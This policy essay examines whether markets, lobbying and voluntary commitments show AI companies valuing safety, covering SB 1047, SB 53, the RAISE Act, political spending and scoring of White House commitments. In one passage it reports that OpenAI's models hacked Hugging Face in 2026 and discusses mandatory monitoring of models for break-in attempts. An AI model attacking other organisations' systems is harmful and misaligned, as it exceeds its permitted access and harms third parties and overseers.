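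If investors believed that Anthropic's safety practices added 5 percent to its value, the premium would be about $75 billion at the offer price. It would be impossible to detect in the share price, because the company's fully diluted value fell by about $260 billion between the opening and the close on the first day of trading, and there is no otherwise identical company without the safety practices to compare it with. Investors will also fund an AI developer that talks much less about safety, since SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June, although they were buying a rocket business as well.

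OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, so it can't yet serve as a comparison. Altman cited safety when he ruled out a listing in 2026, but OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027. If it wouldn't have been ready anyway, the company gave up little by waiting, and the delay is weak evidence of caution.

Anthropic's earlier valuations don't show a penalty for weakening a commitment. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped its pause pledge, and at $965 billion in June. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that nobody forced the company to drop the pledge. Investors didn't abandon Anthropic over it, but revenue was growing so fast that a modest penalty could easily have gone unnoticed.

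Share prices may never reflect the risk of human extinction. As thezvi says, if Anthropic kills everyone, its stock and its bonds will perform identically. An investor who expects a careless company to face lawsuits can sell its shares and buy a careful rival's, but selling would not protect an investor who expects extinction, because no other investment would survive it. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to reward safeguards against accidents they would survive and have to pay for, but very little reason to reward safeguards against extinction.

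### Evidence from other stocks

Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round, wrote in September that "the market knows how to price risk." Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested a version of this claim on thousands of American stocks.

Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Software sorted their vocabulary into 18 topics, and Shen discarded four that had little to do with AI risk. Shen then matched the remaining topics to seven kinds of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, to measure how much news there was about each kind every day. Investors should already have taken predictable news into account, so the study uses only the part of each day's figure that the previous day's did not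 predict. For each stock, Shen estimated

return above the risk-free rate = α + β × (unexpected news) + (ordinary market factors) + ε

A stock with a high β tends to rise when there is more news of that kind than expected. If investors care about this exposure, stocks with high and low β should earn different returns afterwards.

Stock returns varied reliably with exposure to only one category of news, labelled "misinformation". After adjustment for ordinary market factors, the fifth of stocks most exposed to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month more than the least exposed fifth. Returns did not vary reliably with exposure to news about privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm.

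The "misinformation" label is misleading, because the measure comes from a single topic about elections, government policy and AI regulation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that AI policy is becoming clearer. Stocks that do well when policy becomes clearer offer less protection when it is uncertain, so investors demand a higher return for holding them.

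Safety commitments are therefore one kind of policy news among many in the study, and Shen doesn't find that investors reward a company for making them. The voluntary commitments to the White House can't have produced the result, because it also appears in the data up to November 2022, eight months before the first of them. The result is somewhat fragile. Before adjustment for market factors, the difference in returns was 0.43 percentage points a month, which could be due to chance. In the month after Shen sorted the stocks, the gap in β between the top and bottom groups shrank by about 95 percent, so the groups no longer differed much in the exposure that was supposed to explain their returns.

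The study did not test the category closest to this report's subject, AI system failures and safety, because none of the news topics matched it. The study therefore can't show whether investors price that risk.

High returns on a careless AI company's shares could mean that investors are punishing it. Shen cites a 2009 finding by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk that institutions bound by social norms own fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that those shares earn higher returns. If a company will pay $10 a share every year indefinitely, and investors are content with 8 percent a year, the share is worth $125. If many investors refuse to own it and the rest demand 10 percent, it is worth $100. The company then raises less money for each share it sells, but anyone who buys at $100 earns a higher return. To find a reward for safety, researchers would therefore need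 to look at how the share price moves when a company's reputation changes, not just at later returns.

An event study estimates an announcement's effect on a stock by comparing the stock's movement around the announcement with the movement expected given the wider market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to news about AI capabilities, using 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Over the three trading days around a release, the stocks most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points on average. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the difference was about 0.3 points.

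*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of announcements related to Anthropic, found the clearest market reaction around 24 February 2026. Shares fell most sharply among service companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly. Anthropic's new safety policy, which omitted the pause pledge, took effect the same day, but there is no reason to think it caused those falls.

The same method could test safety frameworks, delayed releases and accidents at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which were all listed throughout the period. It would need a lot of announcements. If a stock typically moves by σ percent a day for unrelated reasons, and an announcement is worth d percent, a researcher needs roughly

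n = (2σ/d)²

announcements to tell the effect from chance. With a typical daily movement of 2 percent and an effect of half a percent, 64 would be enough. If the effect were a tenth of a percent, which seems more realistic for a company whose profits come mostly from advertising or office software, it would take 1,600. A serious accident should be easier to detect, because it could cost the company far more than a new safety policy would gain it.

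## How companies' lobbying compares with their safety message

Share prices show little about how investors value safety. Lobbying leaves a better record, because a company that wants a bill changed usually has to tell a lawmaker what to change.

Official disclosures are the least useful part of that record. Companies that lobby the US government must report how much they spend and which bills they raise, but not which side they take. In 2024 Meta reported spending $24.4 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The table below relies mostly on letters and testimony, which are more informative.

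A requested change weakens a duty if it would let a company do less. It narrows the scope if the law would cover fewer companies, models or harms. It makes the duty workable if it would remove an obstacle to compliance without reducing what the duty requires.

| Measure | Company and position | What it asked for | Effect of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, 2022: commented on a draft | General-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves | Narrower scope |
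| EU code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security; Meta refused | Meta objected that the code went beyond the Act | Meta avoided the code but not the Act |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic: support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Liability after a catastrophe in place of most enforcement before one | Weaker duty before harm, stronger incentive after it |
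| California SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta: opposed | OpenAI wanted federal rules instead | No state duty |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic: endorsed | More detail about tests, and powers for regulators to update the rules | Stronger duty |
| California SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI: no support until it became law | Signing the EU code or a federal agreement should count as compliance | Weaker state duty, less duplication |
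| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic: first worried about its breadth, then welcomed the amended law; OpenAI also welcomed it | Anthropic's Jack Clark was concerned about fines on smaller companies | Narrower scope |
| Federal override of state laws, 2025 | OpenAI: in favour; Anthropic: against a ban on state laws without a federal standard | OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government | Weaker duty |
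| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI: supported | States should converge on common safeguards | No clear change |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | OpenAI: endorsed after both had passed the legislature | The governor's signature | No change |
| Amendments to SB 53, 2026 | OpenAI: proposed them | Monitoring of models during training and testing | Stronger duty |

### Anthropic and SB 1047

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test their models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and consider guidance from a new state agency. The state could have sued for large penalties even if a model had harmed nobody.

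Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written, and promised support only if lawmakers made all its proposed changes. Under those changes, companies would still have to publish a protocol but would decide its contents. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or carry out its protocol, misled people about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, a court could consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company had exercised reasonable care.

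Anthropic argued from experience with its own scaling policy, which was less than a year old and the first in the industry. Its leaders, including Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, and applying it to the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models might well have required the wrong tests, and companies would then have been stuck with them.

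But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage, and a $300 million safeguard would cut its probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard saves society $500 million on average, so it is worth buying. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves the company only $100 million on average, and the company does better by taking the risk. Enforcement before any harm occurs avoids this problem. Anthropic later expressed doubt in its S-1 that the insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident, which makes deterrence look weakest for the harms SB 1047 addressed.

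Several of Anthropic's smaller requests made the bill easier to obey. One removed wording that could have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. Another allowed for the fact that a company could not describe every test in reproducible detail before starting a training run that might last months. Others narrowed the bill by removing checks on cloud computing companies' customers and excluding military operations. Dropping the proposed agency and giving companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident weakened the bill.

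Lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, and Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It still objected to the state's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and said the bill's whistleblower protections could be abused.

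Safety advocates were disappointed that the company best known for warning about catastrophe had tried to remove so much of the bill's enforcement. Their complaint is fair about the July letter, but in August Anthropic spoke in favor of a bill that kept mandatory audits and several other provisions it had opposed, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were trying to stop it. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have joined them or said nothing. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

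### How SB 53 became acceptable

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach" and listed the concessions lawmakers had already made to opponents. They had dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models used internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.

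Lawmakers made the last of these amendments on 5 September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. The amended bill contained most of what Anthropic had wanted in July 2024.

| Issue | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Up to the company | Flexible, with state guidance and a duty of reasonable care | Up to the company, which must cover listed topics |
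| New frontier AI agency | None | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency | None |
| Independent audits | No request to add or remove them | Mandatory | Dropped |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | Shorter than Anthropic wanted | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Direct employees only | Broader than Anthropic wanted | Employees who work on safety risks, not contractors |
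| Liability linked to the quality of the plan | Yes | Yes | No |

The bill Anthropic endorsed in 2025, SB 53, lacked an element that the company had called essential in 2024. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic named three essential elements of a good law: transparency about safety plans, incentives to make those plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. It warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own framework or lying about it, but not for writing a weak one.

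Anthropic may have preferred a weak law to another veto. Anthropic (2025) also justified its support by saying that, without a legal requirement, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals. It said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. This is good evidence that the law required little change from Anthropic, but the company could still sensibly want one if it doubted that the voluntary practices would last. In December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

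The maximum penalty of $1 million equals roughly 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. Embarrassment and lawsuits probably matter more to a company of that size.

### OpenAI and the two California bills

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Fifteen months later, the company opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that only the federal government should regulate them, because weapons risks were a national security matter and differing state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California.

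Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to having state bodies enforce safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said almost nothing about whether the required tests were sensible. Anthropic had asked for more changes, but lawmakers could act on its requests, whereas OpenAI's main objection would have applied to any Californian law on frontier models. The threat that companies would leave California was also weak, because the bill covered developers that did business in the state wherever they were based.

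DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company for opposing the bill. They saw a contradiction between this opposition and Altman's repeated calls for regulation. OpenAI's defence is that it wanted federal regulation all along, and it had endorsed several federal bills. One would have given the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress and others supported research and education, but none was a substitute for a duty to prevent catastrophe.

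In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane noted that OpenAI had already committed itself to both. He argued that federal agencies, unlike a state, could carry out tests involving secret information.

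The argument about expertise is sound, and companies do waste effort when they report the same facts to several governments in different forms. But a federal testing agreement is voluntary and a company can negotiate its terms, so under OpenAI's proposal a promise could have replaced a statutory duty. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, calls the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". SB 53 contains a more limited version, under which a state office may designate federal laws or guidance that meet conditions set by the legislature. California decides what counts as equivalent, and a company can't obtain an exemption just by signing an agreement.

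### Public support and private pressure

Critics' most serious allegation is that companies call for regulation in public and resist it in private. The best-documented example is a 2022 document in which OpenAI told European officials in Brussels that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Time magazine published the document in June 2023, shortly after Altman had toured the world calling for rules on AI. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the goal of safe AI.

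Both accounts can be true. The request was also defensible, since a general-purpose model can write poems or sort job applicants, which carry very different risks. But the final law gave such models separate duties and did not classify them all as high-risk, so OpenAI's public campaign for regulation and its private request conflicted on the question that mattered most to the company.

A second dispute concerned SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about the bill. Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. That could explain questions about money,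 but it does not explain as well why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill for the lawsuit.

Companies can also oppose a bill through a trade association, without putting their own names to it or having to explain why they want less regulation. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. An association's members may disagree, so its position is weak evidence of any one member's view.

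The companies divided more clearly in 2025 over state AI laws. In March, OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state rules on frontier AI and offer companies a voluntary partnership. In May, Altman, who had supported licensing two years earlier, told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. A lobbying group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for the ban, and Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July.

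If Anthropic had wanted only to avoid state regulation, it would have had good reason to keep quiet about the ban. It was less helpful to supporters of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Clark said publicly that he worried the bill was too broad and might lead to heavy fines for small companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it covered only developers spending very large sums on training. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the penalties.

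### Political money

The disagreement over state laws soon reached elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted a single national policy and opposed state laws that it thought would slow AI. Its main backers were the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead.

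The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, a figure that includes pledges and money for affiliated organisations. The super PAC's federal filing for the second half of that year recorded only about $50 million, almost all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans in roughly equal amounts. The Brockmans gave as individuals and OpenAI was not a donor, so it would be wrong to count their money as OpenAI's. But an official deciding how seriously to take OpenAI's call for regulation would find it hard to ignore its president's donations.

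On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so the figure comes from Anthropic's own announcement. Affiliated super PACs report what they receive from the nonprofit, but their filings don't show how much of that money came from Anthropic.

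When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future made him the first target of its spending, and a super PAC linked to Public First Action advertised on his behalf. The race came close to a direct contest over the RAISE Act, although primary voters had many other things to consider.

Meta set up its own committees for state elections and by February 2026 had put about $65 million into them, more than three times Anthropic's donation. It wanted state politicians who were friendly to AI development, which is consistent with its refusal to sign the EU code and its opposition to SB 1047. Meta's lobbying contradicted its public message less than OpenAI's did, because Meta had talked less about catastrophe and had seldom asked for strict laws.

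A political donation costs more than a letter, so it is better evidence that a company cares about the result, but it doesn't show why the company cares. Anthropic's $20 million donation could protect the public from a careless industry, or a company that already complies with state rules from rivals that don't. The donation was also small for a company of Anthropic's size.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

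OpenAI's lobbying changed after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 didn't require the company to report the attack, because a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. One of lawmakers' concessions to industry in 2025 was to limit some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. An earlier draft might have covered the attack, depending on its exact wording.

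On 21 August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier. The legislature had only days left in its session, so OpenAI could earn credit for the request with little risk that the state would grant it immediately. Calvin thought OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 was "a little funny", but he welcomed the specific proposal, since many policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before release.

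Some saw a commercial motive in OpenAI's request for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that extra monitoring costs could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made almost the same point to Newsom in 2025, saying that large companies could absorb compliance costs but start-ups often could not. Kimura, whose own business might gain from such a rule, added that the protections may be necessary anyway.

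A monitoring rule with SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt start-ups but not large rivals. OpenAI had already introduced universal monitoring for Astra, its most capable model, and said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". A rule requiring monitoring would therefore cost OpenAI less than a competitor that had not yet paid for it. But OpenAI also had the most notorious recent breach, so a duty to disclose such breaches would have applied to it first.

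OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The rules would cover the few best-funded laboratories and leave out start-ups. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, even if the bill was not the one OpenAI would have designed.

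Lehane also endorsed SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register and be independent. Both bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only the governor. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and said recent advances in capability had changed its view. He wrote that states should "move to fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had told Wiener that frontier regulation had to be federal.

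OpenAI's reversal may well be sincere. Its own models had just attacked another company, which would change many people's minds. But OpenAI also faced the possibility of much harsher rules, which gave it good reason to help write them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in August that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

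### The accord and the export order

Twenty days after Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments", OpenAI signed the White House accord, which is voluntary. This did not strictly contradict the post, which also supported industry standards as an immediate step that would complement law. The accord prepares the way for legislation if lawmakers treat its external auditors as a trial of something to require later, but it takes the place of legislation if they decide the companies are already handling the problem.

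Industry opposition helped remove independent audits from SB 53 in 2025. A year later, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the other signatories of the accord agreed to hire auditors voluntarily. Refusing an audit under SB 53 would have carried a state penalty, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor under the accord breaks a promise to the president, who may or may not object.

Governments can also respond to warnings in ways a company did not ask for. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, a rule meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Amodei had long argued for tight export controls on AI chips to slow China's progress, but he had not asked the government to apply similar controls to Anthropic's own models.

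The government's abrupt restriction hurt Anthropic and left its competitors' models on sale. This counts against the theory that Anthropic warns of danger to obtain favourable rules, because that strategy requires influence over which rules follow from the warnings. The order doesn't disprove the theory, since Anthropic may have tried the strategy and failed.

### Whether voluntary commitments displace law

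In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies can prevent strict laws by regulating themselves. They ran experiments on ordinary voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules.

The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In different versions of the programme, companies promised packaging with either 70 or 30 percent recycled content, and either half the industry or all of it took part.

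Malhotra (2019) found that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The researchers also simulated contests between supporters and opponents of a rule, and reported how often the supporters won, to show what this might mean politically.

| Voluntary programme | Simulated cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, demanding promise | 4% |
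| All companies, modest promise | 16% |

The demanding promise cut the supporters' success by 64 percentage points, and the modest one cut it by 52. An industry could therefore get about four fifths of the political benefit from a much weaker promise if every company joined. A demanding promise from only half the industry had little effect.

If people think about AI in the same way, Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023 would have done little to prevent legislation, because only one company had adopted it. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord are much better suited to preventing it because most of the leading developers signed them, whatever the quality of the promises. Companies therefore also have a political reason to recruit their rivals to a pledge and keep its terms light enough for all of them to sign.

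The comparison calls for caution. Participants answered hypothetical questions, and the percentages come from simulations, not votes in a legislature. People asked the same question twice may also change their answer because they think the researcher expects it. Recycled packaging is easy to understand, and its failures are rarely catastrophic. Other experiments, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, suggest that a corporate announcement can increase support for a law by drawing attention to the problem, and that the effect depends on people's politics.

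In AI, lobbyists and lawmakers have cited the companies' voluntary commitments both for and against legal requirements. OpenAI cited the July 2023 White House commitments in its letter against SB 1047, as part of its case that federal efforts were already addressing the risk. In July 2024, Anthropic pointed to the Seoul commitments as a sign that companies could accept a duty to publish safety plans. In a 2025 press release published by the California State Senate, Wiener cited voluntary undertakings by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in arguing for a law.

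OpenAI's version of the argument doesn't seem to be why SB 1047 failed. Newsom said he objected to how the bill chose which models to cover, and he insisted that California had a role in regulating AI. He signed SB 53 a year later, sixteen months after the Seoul summit, so broad voluntary commitments did not prevent legislation for long.

SB 53 turned the central voluntary practice, publishing and following a safety framework, into a legal duty for large developers. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change. They may not make materially false statements about whether they are complying. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and the EU code gives companies a recognised way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act.

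The voluntary frameworks seem to have set an upper limit on what the law required. Lawmakers made companies publish what the leaders already published, but let them decide how much danger was acceptable. They dropped the audits and the liability rule, which the companies had not adopted voluntarily. The commitments provided the basis for a light law and may have made a stricter one look unnecessary. This second effect is less certain, because political opposition alone could have prevented a stricter law.

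### Which theory fits which company

OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025 best fits an attempt to forestall regulation. It praised regulation in general, but asked the EU for narrower rules, California for no state rules, and the US federal government for a voluntary substitute. Its record in 2026 is harder to classify. A company would want mandatory rules for every leading developer if it feared that less careful competitors would undercut it, but it might also want them if it had already paid for the safeguards or expected stricter rules otherwise.

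Anthropic weakened SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 only once the bill required little more than Anthropic already did. Both actions are consistent with trying to forestall regulation or with wanting to burden large rivals. Forestalling doesn't explain its qualified support for the amended SB 1047, its opposition to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, or its donation to defend such laws. Those actions fit better with wanting competitors to be bound too, though mostly by rules Anthropic can easily meet. The claim that it set out to crush start-ups has the least support, since it repeatedly asked for them to be exempt.

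Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly behaved like other large companies facing new rules. Google and Microsoft signed the EU code while their trade groups fought state laws, and Meta was more open about its opposition. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was unusual in publicly supporting SB 1047 in 2024, when nearly all his competitors opposed it. He had warned about AI for years, but his start-up also trailed OpenAI at the time, so a law that slowed the leaders would have served both his safety concerns and his business.

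## Whether commitments change what companies do

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but most of what frontier developers have promised since 2023 is not legally binding. A voluntary promise has changed a company's conduct only if the company kept it and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. A promise about catastrophic risks also has to hold when keeping it would hurt the company's business, because that is when it matters most.

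### The White House commitments, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the public record of the sixteen companies that signed the eight commitments of 2023. Seven signed that July, eight in September, and Apple a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, report safety results, label AI-generated media, and protect model weights, the files a thief could use to run a model.

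The White House text was too vague to score directly, so the researchers broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they asked separately whether a company attacked its own models to find weaknesses, whether it let outsiders do so, and whether those tests covered every risk the text named. Two researchers scored each company independently, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

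The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, and xAI never signed. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes are consistent with 17.)

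A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a company could have guarded its weights well and said nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues gave no points for undisclosed work because the companies had made their promises publicly, and outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't see whether it was kept. The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points. But some of the other signatories mostly didn't develop models and had few weights to protect.

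High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, several of them because they didn't generate either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. OpenAI came first even though it had disbanded a safety team seven months before the study ended in December 2024. It had promised that team a fifth of its computing power, but the promise wasn't one of the eight commitments scored.

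The study can't show that the commitments caused any of this conduct, because it has no scores from before the companies signed and none for companies that didn't sign. Suppose signatories had improved from 40 to 53 percent while similar companies that never signed went from 38 to 50. The commitments would account for only about one point of the improvement. Every signatory described what its models could do, but a company has to do that anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

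Other organisations grade companies against standards of their own. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, then asked eight outside experts to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. Experts can judge quality better than yes-or-no indicators can, but another panel might have graded differently, and the institute campaigns against building superintelligence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers revised the indicators in between.

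### What happened in the chemical industry

Older industries offer better evidence on whether companies would have acted without a commitment. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American chemical industry's trade association later responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. For many years no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association didn't expel members that fell short.

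In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using official figures on toxic releases. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. The industry became cleaner over the period, but members didn't improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Because members' pollution also fell, looking only at them would have made the programme seem effective.

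Later research is slightly more favourable. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but in a separate study they found that members had considerably fewer accidents. This is possibly because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, voluntary AI commitments should work best at preventing failures that hurt the developer.

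Outside audits seem to help, though their quality varies. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires companies to have an outside auditor. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American factories with the certificate broke pollution rules less often and cut their emissions faster than others. Better-run factories were probably more likely to seek certification, and the researchers tried to correct for this, but such corrections are never perfect.

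An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides stronger evidence. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditor independence matters even more for AI companies, because outsiders have fewer ways to check them than they have to check factories.

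The evidence that AI companies' commitments change what companies do is mostly testimony. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of what recruits want. The exaggeration wouldn't stop the method from working, but neither account shows which practices spread this way.

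### Promises that came due

Several promises have become expensive or inconvenient since 2023.

| Promise | Original terms | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: define its next safety level | September 2023: define the fourth level by the time it reached the third | October 2024: revised the scheme. May 2025: released a third-level model without the detailed definition |
| Anthropic: pause | September 2023: pause training or delay release whenever safeguards lagged behind capabilities | February 2026: removed the pledge |
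| OpenAI: alignment research | July 2023: 20 percent of the computing power "secured to date", over four years | May 2024: disbanded the team |
| OpenAI: release limits | December 2023: release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google: model reports | July 2023: publish a report with each significant new model | March 2025: released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its first report |
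| xAI: safety framework | February 2025: replace its draft within three months | August 2025: published the replacement |

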